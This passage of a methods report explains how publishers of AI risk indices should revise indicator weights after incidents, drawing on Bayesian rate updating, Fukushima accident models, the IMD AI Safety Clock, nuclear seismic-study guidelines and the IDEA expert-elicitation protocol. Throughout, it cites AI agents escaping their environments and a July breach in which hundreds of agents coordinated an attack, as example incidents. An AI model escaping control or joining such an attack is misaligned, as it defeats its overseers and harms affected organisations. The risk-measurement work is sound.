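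Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk of losing control of AI agents is high. Suppose also that the chance of an agent escaping in a given year is 60% if the risk is high and 20% if it is low. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and an escape raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 43%. If escapes were common either way, with chances of 95% and 90%, an escape would raise the estimate only to 21%.

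The rule also limits how much an expected event can raise the probability of $H$. In the form Lévêque uses, an incident multiplies that probability by $P(d\mid H)/P(d)$. The numerator can't exceed 1, so an expert who had given the incident a 90% chance can raise the probability of $H$ by a factor of 1.11 at most. An expert who had given it a 10% chance could raise the probability up to tenfold, but should leave it unchanged if the incident was equally unlikely under both hypotheses.

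The formula does not include news coverage. Any new facts that reporters uncover about an incident are evidence, but further articles repeating those facts add no evidence.

### Updating a rate

Many risk estimates are rates, such as escapes per year. Suppose incidents happen independently at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$. Under the usual model for such counts, the Poisson distribution, the probability of $k$ incidents in $t$ years is proportional to $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda t}$. A gamma distribution, proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$, can describe what an expert believes about $\lambda$ beforehand. Its mean is $a/b$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

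$$\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}\times\lambda^{k}e^{-\lambda t}=\lambda^{(a+k)-1}e^{-(b+t)\lambda}$$

The result is another gamma distribution, with mean $(a+k)/(b+t)$. The expert's prior belief therefore works like a memory of $a$ incidents in $b$ years, to which the new incidents and years are added. Two experts can agree on the rate and still differ in how much experience their estimate is worth:

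| Prior belief | Mean rate before | After a year with one incident | After a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 5 | 0.20 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| a = 10, b = 50 | 0.20 | 11/51 = 0.22 | 10/51 = 0.196 |

Both experts are right to move as far as they do. A publisher who had collected only their best estimates, both 0.2, couldn't tell whether the first had overreacted. Lévêque points out that experts can state the strength of an estimate along with the estimate itself.

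After the incident and four quiet years, both experts' estimates return to exactly 0.2, because they originally expected one incident in five years. If experts raise their estimates after incidents but never lower them in quiet years, the estimates will drift upwards even if the true rate of incidents doesn't change.

Suppose each weight in an index is proportional to a risk's expected harm per year, and loss of control has a weight of 0.30. If the incident changes only the experts' estimates of the escape rate, the first expert's weight rises to 0.42 and the second's to 0.32. If the indicator value already records that rate, the experts should update the value instead, because raising the weight as well would count the incident twice.

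### What Fukushima did to the estimated accident rate

Three reactors melted down in the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, asked how much this should raise the estimated rate of core meltdowns. Their list contains ten since 1959, with Fukushima counted as one. They ran four models on it, with these results per 100,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year):

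| Model | Before Fukushima | After Fukushima | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 61.8 | 66.7 | 1.08 |
| Gamma-Poisson update | 40.7 | 43.9 | 1.08 |
| Rate with a steady trend over time | 0.97 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Recent years count more | 4.4 | 195 | 44 |

The prior for the gamma-Poisson model comes from a study by US regulators, in which engineers calculated the chance of a meltdown from the chances of separate failures. It is equivalent to having seen one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Adding the nine accidents in about 14,600 reactor-years before Fukushima gives an estimated rate of (1 + 9)/(10,000 + 14,600) accidents per reactor-year. One more accident raises that estimate by only about 10%.

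In these two models, a reactor in 1965 is as dangerous as one in 2010, although seven of the ten meltdowns happened before 1981. The third model allows for progress by letting the rate change steadily. The fourth multiplies both $a$ and $b$ by 0.814 every year before adding the new data. An accident from ten years ago then counts about 13% as much as a new one, and the last meltdown before Fukushima, in East Germany in 1989, counts about 1% as much. This model's estimate had fallen close to zero by 2010, so a single accident raised it 44-fold.

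Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the fourth model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that the years are independent. Most reactors running in one year are still running the next, so an accident can reveal a weakness that others share. They call the jump substantial but not unrealistic. The operator and a weak regulator had ignored evidence from the 1980s of large tsunamis in the area, and other countries may have similar plants and regulators. Their summary reports a tenfold increase, but their table gives 44.

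The 44 is hard to accept at face value. The yearly discount reduces the weight of safe operation as well as accidents, so two decades in which several hundred reactors ran without a meltdown have little effect on the estimate. A single number represents both progress in safety and the loss of old evidence, which need not happen at the same rate. The case for the model also depends on what counts as an accident. In the published version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) compared three definitions and found that independence failed as the definition widened to include less serious events.

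Fukushima can be counted as one accident or three. If it is three, the constant-rate model gives a rise of about 30% instead of 8%. Lévêque himself counted three in his 2013 paper. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses a narrower list, which has three core damage events worldwide if Fukushima counts as one and five if it counts as three.

An accident can also make the next one less likely. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) analysed 174 nuclear accidents and found that the rate of costly accidents per reactor dropped significantly after Chernobyl. *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) likewise rejects the assumption that accidents are independent, partly because accidents change safety standards. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the July breach,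 so a model updated only on the breach may overstate the remaining danger.

### Counting AI incidents

The formula needs an incident count and an amount of experience, and both are uncertain for AI. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a raw count combines how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how often people report the harm.

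Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7, but their share of the total fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. After allowing for error, the researchers put the probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell at only 59%. An index of total harm should reflect the rise in harmful conversations, while an index of how safe the systems are should reflect the fall in their share.

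Changes in reporting can look like changes in risk. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention inflates the count in the AI Incident Database, but incidents also get less coverage as AI becomes routine, and the second effect is probably larger. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for incidents with self-driving vehicles, so a recent half-year that looks quiet may not have been. The disclosures that other developers made after the July breach are evidence, but they count toward the dates when the incidents happened, so many disclosures in one month don't mean that many accidents happened that month.

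Several incidents may have one cause. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats runs of an agent that share a task or a swarm as one cluster when it calculates uncertainty. By that reasoning, the 700 agents that joined the July attack are much closer to one event than to 700. Clustering is one reason incident counts can vary more from period to period than they would if incidents were independent. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses a negative-binomial model because real incident counts vary more than a Poisson model allows.

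It's also unclear how much we can learn about one developer from an incident at another. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that ranks 2,034 past incidents by their relevance to a given AI product, comparing the text of the descriptions and features such as the type of technology and the setting. An incident on a different subject can be more useful than a closer match. For a digital wallet, the tool picked a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations, because the wallet also holds sensitive data.

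Participants in a 21-person study wanted to know how the failure had happened and what safeguards the new product had, and Tang and colleagues added both as features. They acknowledge that recording that a safeguard exists doesn't show whether it would stop that particular failure. The relevance scores also aren't probabilities. A language model, GPT-4o, produced the ratings used to train the tool and also judged the results, although its judgments matched a human rater's on 86% of 50 sampled comparisons. An index publisher could use such a tool to find incidents worth discussing, but not to calculate how far to move an estimate.

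These choices can matter more than the incident. The table starts from the weaker prior belief, one incident in five years, and counts the same year in different ways:

| How the analyst counts the year | Calculation | New mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| One incident in one system | (1 + 1)/(5 + 1) | 0.33 |
| One incident, but two systems in use | (1 + 1)/(5 + 2) | 0.29 |
| One reported incident, with half of all incidents reported | (1 + 1)/(5 + 0.5) | 0.36 |
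| Three incidents with one cause, counted separately | (1 + 3)/(5 + 1) | 0.67 |
| One incident in another developer's system, half as relevant | (1 + 0.5)/(5 + 0.5) | 0.27 |

Poor reporting also makes a year without reported incidents less informative. If people report only half of all incidents, such a year lowers the estimate to 0.18 instead of 0.17.

### What a near miss is worth

Near misses are useful evidence because they are usually more common than disasters. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure does harm. It proposes measuring the probability of failure partly from logs of failures that someone caught before the system acted. Aviation has a mature, confidential system for reporting near misses, while practice in AI varies widely.

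Suppose experts expect 0.2 escapes a year and think one escape in ten does serious harm, so they expect 0.02 seriously harmful escapes a year. Then an agent escapes and does little damage. This incident raises the estimated escape rate but lowers the estimated share of escapes that do serious harm. If the experts are as confident in that share as they would be after seeing ten escapes, one of them seriously harmful, it falls from one in ten to one in eleven.

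With the weaker prior belief about the rate, the expected number of harmful escapes rises from 0.02 to 0.030. With the stronger one, it falls slightly, to 0.0196, because that expert already knew how often escapes happen and has learned mainly that this one was mild. So a near miss can properly alarm one expert and reassure another. This reasoning doesn't justify how participants responded in the Mars rover experiment, because they already knew the odds. For AI agents, experts know little about how often escapes happen or how often they cause harm. They should check whether a safeguard or luck limited the damage, because luck is a poor reason to lower their estimate of how often escapes cause harm.

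### When the weight means importance

An importance weight represents how much one indicator should count relative to another, not how often incidents occur. Another escape is therefore no reason to think that each escape matters more. An incident justifies a new importance weight only if it shows that the harm is more severe than the panel assumed, reveals a causal link the panel missed, or leads people to change what they value.

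A single event can matter most for estimates of severity. Fukushima was one of the 174 accidents that Wheatley and colleagues analysed, so it barely affects the overall frequency, but it accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage. Including it makes the average accident about two and a half times as costly. Suppose a panel's estimate of the harm from an escape counts as much as ten past incidents, and a new escape does ten times the expected harm. The average rises by 82%, and a weight of 0.30 based on severity becomes 0.44. The evidence for such a large change is fragile because it rests almost entirely on one case.

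Causal links are harder to put into numbers. Bizet and Lévêque read Fukushima mainly as a lesson about regulators. Engineers' estimates had assumed that operators follow the rules perfectly, and the accident showed that a regulator without independence or power may fail to enforce those rules. This would be a reason for an index of nuclear risk to give regulatory quality more weight relative to reactor design. A causal lesson can also lower a weight. If an AI developer with excellent audit results suffers a serious breach that the audits should have caught, the audit indicator predicts less than the panel had thought.

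Evidence can't settle how far a weight should move when the change is in the panel's values. One participant in the RiskLens study wanted assessments to cover damage to users and society, not just to a company's reputation. Tang and colleagues distinguish this kind of change in criteria from the arrival of more evidence, and note that people can find a new criterion by rethinking old incidents. A panel may change its values after an incident, but it should record that as its reason for changing the weight. It could also ask whether it would have made the same change after an equally harmful incident that no newspaper covered. If not, the new weight probably reflects the attention the incident received.

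### Do early warnings deserve extra weight?

A serious objection to this arithmetic is that an early sign of catastrophe should count for more than its likelihood ratio. A catastrophe may happen only once, so nobody can wait for a reliable rate, and ignoring a true warning could do far more harm than heeding a false one.

The statistical part of the objection is right. The Fukushima estimates show how much depends on the choice of model. An expert who suspects that a new accident reveals a flaw shared by many systems should change the weight more than the constant-rate model allows. That larger change still reflects only the incident's proper statistical weight, calculated with less confidence in one model, with nothing added because the incident was frightening.

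Suppose a safeguard costs 5 units and would prevent a catastrophe costing 1,000. It is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%, so an incident that raises the estimate only slightly, from 0.4% to 0.6%, is enough to change the decision. The 1,000 already accounts for the size of the catastrophe. Raising the probability to 5% because the stakes are high would count the stakes twice, and would also justify safeguards costing up to 50 units.

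Bizet and Lévêque describe a rule that keeps caution apart from the estimates:

$$\text{cost used for the decision}=\alpha\times\text{worst-case expected cost}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{best-case expected cost}$$

For one type of reactor, their inputs imply an expected accident cost of about €20,600 per reactor-year in the best case and €20.6 million in the worst. The decision-maker uses about €2.1 million if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and about €10.3 million if it is 0.5. A government that becomes more cautious after an accident can raise $\alpha$ openly, without claiming that the probabilities have changed.

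Strong action can itself do harm, which is another reason to keep the estimates accurate. Lévêque cites research by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer on the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Americans flew less and drove more. The extra road deaths exceeded the number of passengers who had died on the hijacked planes. But Abraham and colleagues point out that decisions about whether to step up oversight of AI can't wait for perfect data.

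So the argument from catastrophe mostly supports stronger action at the same weight. It supports a higher weight if the index is meant to measure urgency and its label makes that clear. In the three-indicator example, the new indicator value took the score to 0.51, and the alarmed panel's new weight took it to 0.55. A regulator that inspects any developer scoring 0.55 or more could lower its threshold to 0.50 after the escape. It would then inspect the same developer without changing what the weights mean.

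## Should weights be fixed, revised on a schedule, or revised after events?

Even if experts know how far an incident should move a weight, the published weight changes only when somebody asks them again, so the publisher of an AI risk index needs a policy on when to ask. The arithmetic below holds in any field, but the practical evidence comes from one gauge of AI risk, nuclear safety, and an index of countries' readiness for epidemics. None of these cases compares different policies on the same index.

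### Four policies

A *snapshot* is a set of weights that the publisher dates and then leaves unchanged. Readers therefore know that any later change in a score comes from the indicator values, and nobody can change the weights under pressure. A snapshot also gives later surveys a baseline, as the MIT panel's answers from late 2025 do. The drawback is that the weights become outdated. An index that still used those answers in 2030 would not reflect anything experts had learned since.

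*Scheduled revision* means eliciting the weights again at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened. Quiet periods then count as evidence, and nobody chooses when each revision happens. Suppose experts overreact for two months after an incident, and the incident comes at a random time of year. A yearly survey has about one chance in six of falling within those two months, while a survey prompted by the incident almost certainly will. But some scheduled surveys will change nothing, and the weights may not reflect an important discovery for most of a year.

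*Event-triggered revision* means eliciting the weights again when a particular kind of event occurs. The best argument for it is that experts don't learn at a steady rate. If an incident shows that agents can coordinate an attack in a way the panel had thought impossible, the old weights are immediately out of date, and people who rely on the index may have to make decisions the next month. But somebody has to decide which incidents count, just when that decision matters most to the companies involved. A developer whose agents escaped will want the publisher to call the escape minor, while its critics will want it called serious.

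The remaining option is a schedule with pre-stated triggers, in which the publisher keeps fixed review dates but lists in advance the events that would bring the next review forward. Because the list is written before the incident, nobody can tailor it to a particular company. Good triggers are hard to write. "At least one death" would have missed the July breach of Hugging Face, and "a serious loss of control" would have led to disputes over what counts as serious. "Agents acting outside their assigned environment, as confirmed by an outside investigator" would have covered the breach. Press coverage is a poor trigger because it picks out salient incidents rather than informative ones.

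| Policy | Staleness | Cost | Comparability over time | Openness to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Grows every year | One survey | Complete | Low once the weights are out |
| Scheduled | Up to one interval | Predictable, sometimes for little change | Breaks on known dates | Low, though lobbyists know the dates too |
| Event-triggered | Low after an incident, unlimited in quiet periods | Unpredictable | Breaks just when readers want to compare before and after | High |
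| Schedule with triggers | Up to one interval, less after a listed event | The schedule plus occasional extra reviews | Breaks on known dates and after some events | Depends on how exact the triggers are |

### The quiet years that nobody counts

Event-triggered revision biases estimates upward even if every expert reasons perfectly. For example, the expert with the weaker prior in the gamma-Poisson example (a = 1, b = 5) raises their estimated rate from 0.2 to 0.33 after an incident in year one, and the publisher prints the new figure. After nine more years without an incident, the expert's estimate should be 2/15, or 0.13, which is lower than before the incident. But the published figure is still 0.33, because no event has prompted anyone to ask the expert again.

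The table shows the published rate under each policy, with a five-year interval for the schedules.

| End of year | Up-to-date rate | Snapshot | After events only | Every five years | Every five years and after events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
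| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The five-year schedule misses the rise because four quiet years have cancelled it by the time of the first survey. This is a serious failing if a regulator used the index in the meantime, but harmless if nobody did. Adding a trigger for revision after an event fixes the problem, although the raised figure then stays in place until year five.

If a weight is proportional to expected harm, the error carries over to the weight. In the earlier example, the incident raised the weight on loss of control from 0.30 to 0.42. After the nine quiet years it should be about 0.22, but it would still be 0.42 if weights were revised only after events.

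This is only one possible history, and in others more incidents would follow. Suppose the true rate is 0.2 and incidents arrive at random. After ten years, a publisher who updates every year will show 0.20 on average across all possible histories, while one who updates only after incidents will show about 0.28, which is 40% too high. This happens even if the publisher is neither frightened nor careless, because they publish the estimate only when an incident has just raised it and leave out the declines between incidents.

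The size of the error depends on how much experience the estimate already contains. If the last incident came at time $T$ and it is now time $t$, then

$$\frac{\text{published rate}}{\text{up-to-date rate}}=\frac{b+t}{b+T}$$

In the example, the ratio is 15/6, or 2.5. If the last incident had come in year 100, the ratio after nine years without another would be only 114/105, or 1.09. So the bias is much larger in a young field such as AI agent safety than in one with a century of records.

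Experts' reactions to an incident may fade with time. Managers who hoarded cash after nearby hurricanes had drawn it down again within two years. If a panel reacts in the same way, a survey a few months after an incident would measure the reaction near its peak, and a policy of revising weights only after incidents would keep the resulting weights until the next one.

A publisher can partly reduce the bias by letting reassuring events trigger reviews too, such as the release of a new safety standard that developers demonstrably follow. A year without incidents is also evidence, but it contains no event to trigger a review, so scheduled reviews are needed to take it into account.

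### The AI Safety Clock

IMD, a business school in Switzerland, publishes an AI Safety Clock that expresses the danger from uncontrolled artificial general intelligence as minutes to midnight. IMD launched it at 29 minutes and described the setting as symbolic (IMD, 2024). According to the project's page, *AI Safety Clock*, IMD combines data with expert opinion, using a dashboard that tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. The clock gives one overall reading, so it can show when a publisher revises a judgment but not how individual weights change. The settings up to September 2025 come from IMD (2025) and the latest from IMD (2026).

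| Date | Minutes to midnight | Months since the previous setting |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | |
| December 2024 | 26 | 3 |
| February 2025 | 24 | 2 |
| September 2025 | 20 | 7 |
| March 2026 | 18 | 6 |

All four moves went towards midnight, but this alone can't show that the clock is biased. One would expect it from a publisher who revises after alarming news, but also if the risk kept rising, and AI systems did become much more capable and more autonomous over those 18 months. Even if each move had been equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

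In September 2025, IMD said it had moved its clock partly because agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment". In March 2026 it moved the clock again and described the most defining shift of the previous six months in almost the same words. Companies may well have adopted agents far more widely in between, but readers can't tell how much of the March move rests on a development that IMD had already counted in September. An index could avoid this by requiring each review to list only the evidence that is new since the last one.

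The effect of good news is also hard to trace. Michael Wade, who directs the IMD centre behind the clock, says that effective regulation could slow or even reverse it. The March announcement mentions that the European Union had begun to enforce its AI law, but also lists many developments that would advance the clock, such as the Pentagon's push for military AI. IMD published only the net change of two minutes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the European law held the clock back at all.

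In March, IMD also named signals to watch before the next move, including whether frontier models begin to coordinate with other AI systems. The coordinated attack on Hugging Face in July looks very much like that signal. Yet IMD's page still showed 18 minutes in early September, about seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and searches up to early October 2026 found no later move. IMD hadn't promised to act on any single event, and its last two moves came about half a year apart, so it may be working to a rough schedule. Either way, the signals didn't work as triggers, because IMD set no definitions or deadlines for them.

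The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reassesses the Doomsday Clock, which inspired IMD's, every year, according to Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026). In January 2026, the Bulletin set it at 85 seconds to midnight. Unlike IMD's clock, it has moved both ways. Mawson (2026), in *‘AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight’*, cites a tally of 18 moves forward and 8 back since 1947. That is about one move every three years, so the Bulletin left the clock unchanged in most years.

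A regular review date doesn't guarantee balance, however. Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* (2026) reports that the clock has moved steadily closer to midnight since 1991, apart from one reversal in 2010, and that some critics compare its warnings to the boy who cried wolf. *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine*, a commentary by an enthusiast for technology, argues that the adjustments have followed elite anxiety at least as much as measured danger. It cites the 1960s, when the clock moved away from midnight despite nuclear near misses. The clock also moved away from midnight in 1991, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed an arms treaty. Both cases fit the problem of the quiet years, since people notice a treaty more than a decade in which nothing goes wrong.

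### How nuclear safety handles old expert judgments

Earthquake engineers have had to specify when an expert study is too old to use. Records of large earthquakes are too short to settle how strongly the ground might shake at a nuclear plant, so experts consider competing models and give each a weight. These weights work as probabilities that a model is right, while indicator weights express importance, but both go out of date in much the same way. The procedure is called SSHAC, after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee that designed it. It has four levels, from a small Level 1 study to Level 3 and 4 studies with many experts and a series of workshops.

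The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2012 *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* treats every study as a snapshot in time and holds that the passage of time isn't necessarily a reason to replace one. It recommends a fixed term for checking whether a study needs an update, but not for the update itself, because too few studies were old enough to show how long one stays valid.

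Experts had redone only one high-level study by then, an assessment of the volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. About 12 years after the original, they redid the assessment from scratch, considering all the new data and methods, and the results changed very little. NRC also cites the case to show that negotiations with a regulator can lead to an update even when the applicant thinks it unnecessary. The small change in results is a weak argument against automatic replacement, because it comes from a single case and people could be confident of it only after the experts had done the new study.

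The US Department of Energy similarly requires its nuclear facilities to review their natural hazard assessments at least every ten years, according to INL (2016), a report from the Idaho National Laboratory. If the reviewers find that nothing needs to change, they must document that finding. An AI index could adopt this rule with little effort by publishing a dated notice when its panel reviews the weights and keeps them. Readers would then know that the panel had considered the years without major incidents.

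The NRC also sees merit in continuous checking, in which someone evaluates new information as it arrives, so users know at any time whether a study still holds. The agency considers this especially effective in fields where methods change fast, such as the study of tsunami hazards, but it requires someone to monitor new information permanently and know enough to judge what matters.

In 2018, NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* replaced this advice with a more detailed procedure. Analysts first carry out a small Level 1 study with current information. They then compare it with the existing study on six points, and each has a rough counterpart in an AI index:

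| Question about a seismic study | Counterpart for an AI index |
|---|---|
| Have the data, models or methods changed? | Have incidents or tests taught experts anything new? |
| Would this change the inputs to the calculation? | Would experts now give different weights? |
| Would it change the calculated hazard? | Would scores or ranks move? |
| Have the technical reasons changed, even if the result hasn't? | Do the panel's written reasons for the old weights still hold? |
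| How does the new hazard compare with what engineers designed the plant for? | How does the new score compare with the one on which existing safeguards rest? |
| Would the risk exceed its target? | Would a developer cross a limit that a regulator uses? |

An incident can invalidate the reason for a weight even if the weight stays the same. Suppose a panel gave loss of control a weight of 0.30 because its members thought that agents couldn't coordinate. After July, that reason no longer holds. If the experts still arrive at 0.30, perhaps because safeguards have improved, the publisher can keep the number but should replace the explanation. Otherwise the next panel will build on an argument that nobody believes.

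After the comparison, analysts can replace the whole study, revise the parts that new information affects, refine a regional study for a particular site, correct a non-technical error, or leave the study as it is. Partial revision is harder in an index because the weights must add up to 1. If a panel changes only the weight for loss of control, the publisher has to scale the other weights in proportion, which assumes that their relative sizes are still right. NRC sets a similar condition for partial revisions, under which analysts must consider how a change to one element affects the rest.

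An event can set off the same process. Fukushima prompted plant operators to screen every nuclear power plant in the United States against its original design, and they used that comparison to decide what needed to change. A trigger in an AI index should likewise start a review, which may well leave the old weights in place. A practical approach would be to question a small part of the panel first and call back everyone only if their answers have changed. *Assessing the need for an update of a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* describes an application of this kind of screening, with a Level 1 study as part of a periodic review.

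The 2018 guidelines give no explicit rule for how much has to change before an update is worthwhile, and rely on expert judgment with full documentation. The 2012 guidelines suggest agreeing on a threshold, such as a percentage change in the figures that engineers design for. They also warn that a different group of equally qualified experts would get a slightly different answer from the same data. The same is true of AI panels, so if a publisher issued new weights after every shift too small to distinguish from random variation, the revisions would mostly be noise.

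Thresholds can also cause a publisher to miss slow drift. Suppose the publisher changes a weight only after experts' answers shift by at least 0.05, and the answers shift by 0.03 a year in the same direction. The publisher will never act if each review compares the new answers with the previous year's. Comparing them with the published weights instead would lead it to act in the second year, when the gap reaches 0.06.

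An AI index can use this procedure but not the ten-year interval. The geology under a power plant hardly changes in a decade, whereas LEAP's experts raised their average judgment of AI's impact within nine months. But that rise was small, and a large survey can take months to publish, as MIT's did, so a yearly check seems reasonable, with a full survey only when the check finds a difference. No one has tested that interval, though, and it is based on one panel's answers to a question that wasn't about weights.

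### Keeping old and new scores comparable

Whenever the weights change, the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. *Back-casting* makes them comparable by recomputing the past scores with the new weights. In the three-indicator example, an escape in year two raised the loss-of-control value from 0.4 to 0.7, and the alarmed panel then raised that indicator's weight from 0.30 to 0.45. Suppose the publisher adopts the new weights in year three, when better safeguards have lowered the loss-of-control value to 0.65. The other two values stay the same throughout.

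| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control value | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Score with the old weights throughout | 0.420 | 0.510 | 0.495 |
| Score with the new weights throughout (back-cast) | 0.416 | 0.551 | 0.528 |
| Score if the weights change in year 3 without adjustment | 0.420 | 0.510 | 0.528 |
| Chain-linked score | 0.420 | 0.510 | 0.489 |

Without adjustment, the score rises by 0.018 in year three, although the danger fell and both sets of weights agree that it fell. Recomputing year two with the new weights separates the two effects:

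$$\underbrace{0.528-0.510}_{+0.018}=\underbrace{(0.551-0.510)}_{\text{new weights: }+0.041}+\underbrace{(0.528-0.551)}_{\text{new values: }-0.023}$$

The split depends slightly on which change is calculated first. With the old weights, the improvement in safeguards is worth 0.015 instead of 0.023, which leaves 0.033 for the new weights. A publisher can report both versions or their average, as long as it uses the same method every time.

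The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for epidemics, faced this problem. Its first edition appeared in October 2019, just before COVID-19, and its second in December 2021, with a revised framework and additional questions. The publishers recalculated the 2019 scores under the new framework so that readers could compare the two years without the change in framework affecting the results. To separate the effect of new weights from that of new questions, a publisher has to change them one at a time.

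Back-casting has its own drawbacks. It needs past values for every indicator, and nobody can run a new test on the world of two years ago. It also changes scores that people have already acted on. In the example, the developer's year-two score rises from 0.510 to 0.551. Under the new weights, a regulator that inspects every developer at 0.55 or above should have inspected this one a year earlier, even though those weights didn't exist at the time. The back-cast scores also contain hindsight, because the new weights reflect what the panel learned from the escape. The original scores should therefore remain available, with their dates, beside the recomputed ones.

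*Chain-linking* leaves the old scores alone. Statistical offices use it for consumer price indices, which weight each price by the share of spending that goes on it. As people's spending changes, the office has to bring in new weights without making the switch look like inflation. It calculates the index with both sets of weights for one overlapping period, then scales the new series so that the two agree there. In the example, year two is the overlap:

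$$0.510\times\frac{0.528}{0.551}=0.489$$

The linked series falls by 4% in year three, exactly as the new weights imply, and nobody has to revise a published score.

The method suits a single series over time much better than a ranking. Suppose a second developer had a loss-of-control value of 0.4 in year two and reached the same 0.65 as the first developer in year three. The two would then have identical values on every indicator, but the second developer's scaling factor would be 0.420/0.416 rather than 0.510/0.551, so its linked score would be 0.534, against 0.489 for the first. Linked scores can also fail to return to their starting point. If the first developer's loss-of-control value went back to 0.4 in year four, all its indicators would match their year-one values, but its linked score would be 0.385 instead of 0.420.

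An index that ranks developers therefore needs back-casting. A publisher that tracks one overall figure, such as average risk across the industry, can use chain-linking if it cares more about whether the figure is rising than about its level.

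## How should a panel be asked so that an incident does not distort its answers?

Under any revision policy except a permanent snapshot, some surveys will come soon after an incident. The organisers can still decide what the experts read, how the questions are worded, and when the experts see one another's answers. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from ecology and political forecasting. Some AI projects use similar procedures, but they estimate risks rather than weights, and none was designed to measure the effect of an incident.

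### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a two-round Delphi study that grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes each step.

To investigate, 10 to 20 experts with varied backgrounds first clarify what the questions mean. They may consult any source and talk to anyone except one another. Each expert then answers privately. A question about a quantity has four parts, in this order:

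1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

For the probability of a single event, the organisers leave out the fourth part, because people find it hard to say how confident they are in a probability.

Asking experts for the extremes before their best guess keeps them from fixing on that guess and makes them consider the evidence on both sides. This may help most after an incident, when the news mostly gives reasons for a high answer, although this is an inference.

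Because experts choose their own confidence levels, analysts stretch or shrink each range to a common level, such as 80%. If $L$, $U$ and $B$ are the lowest, highest and best estimates and $C$ is the stated confidence in percent, then

$$\text{low}=B-(B-L)\times\frac{80}{C}\qquad \text{high}=B+(U-B)\times\frac{80}{C}$$

Suppose an expert expects three escapes by AI agents next year and is 60% confident that the number will be between one and nine. The 80% range is then about 0.3 to 11. A new best guess of five after an incident would still be well inside that range. A new best guess of 15 would mean that the expert either learned something very surprising or overreacted, and the organisers should ask which.

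In the discussion, everyone sees all the answers under codenames. A facilitator picks out contrasting ones and asks what could make the true figure high or low. The aim is to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private. The analysts average the lowest, best and highest values separately, counting each expert equally. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge recent studies in which this did worse than combining full probability distributions, but keep it because participants understand it easily.

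The protocol is meant for questions of fact, not value judgments. It can help a panel estimate how much damage an escape does, but not decide how heavily to weigh a death against a loss of privacy. A panel could still give importance weights in two private rounds, but those weights have no true value to compare them with, so tests of accuracy don't apply to them.

### Evidence that it improves accuracy

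Researchers have tested the parts of the protocol separately and together. According to Hemming and colleagues, several of whom worked on these tests, experts were less overconfident when they stated their own confidence and analysts adjusted the ranges afterwards. Adding a discussion to an ordinary Delphi study made answers more accurate. The full protocol did well in a forecasting tournament on world politics that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011.

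In one example, a group of experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. Their average fell from 10.16 to 0.32 after discussion, and the true figure was 0.14. One extreme answer had caused nearly all of the original error. Every other expert had answered 0.50 or less in the first round, so taking the median would have removed most of the error without any discussion. After an incident, one badly frightened expert could pull up a panel's average in the same way. A discussion would let colleagues find out whether that expert knows something they don't or has misread the question.

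*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a larger test, also on the Great Barrier Reef. In it, 76 people in eight randomly assigned groups estimated 14 future events there, and the researchers compared the estimates with what happened. They present the test as a demonstration that the protocol can improve judgments under practical limits on time and money.

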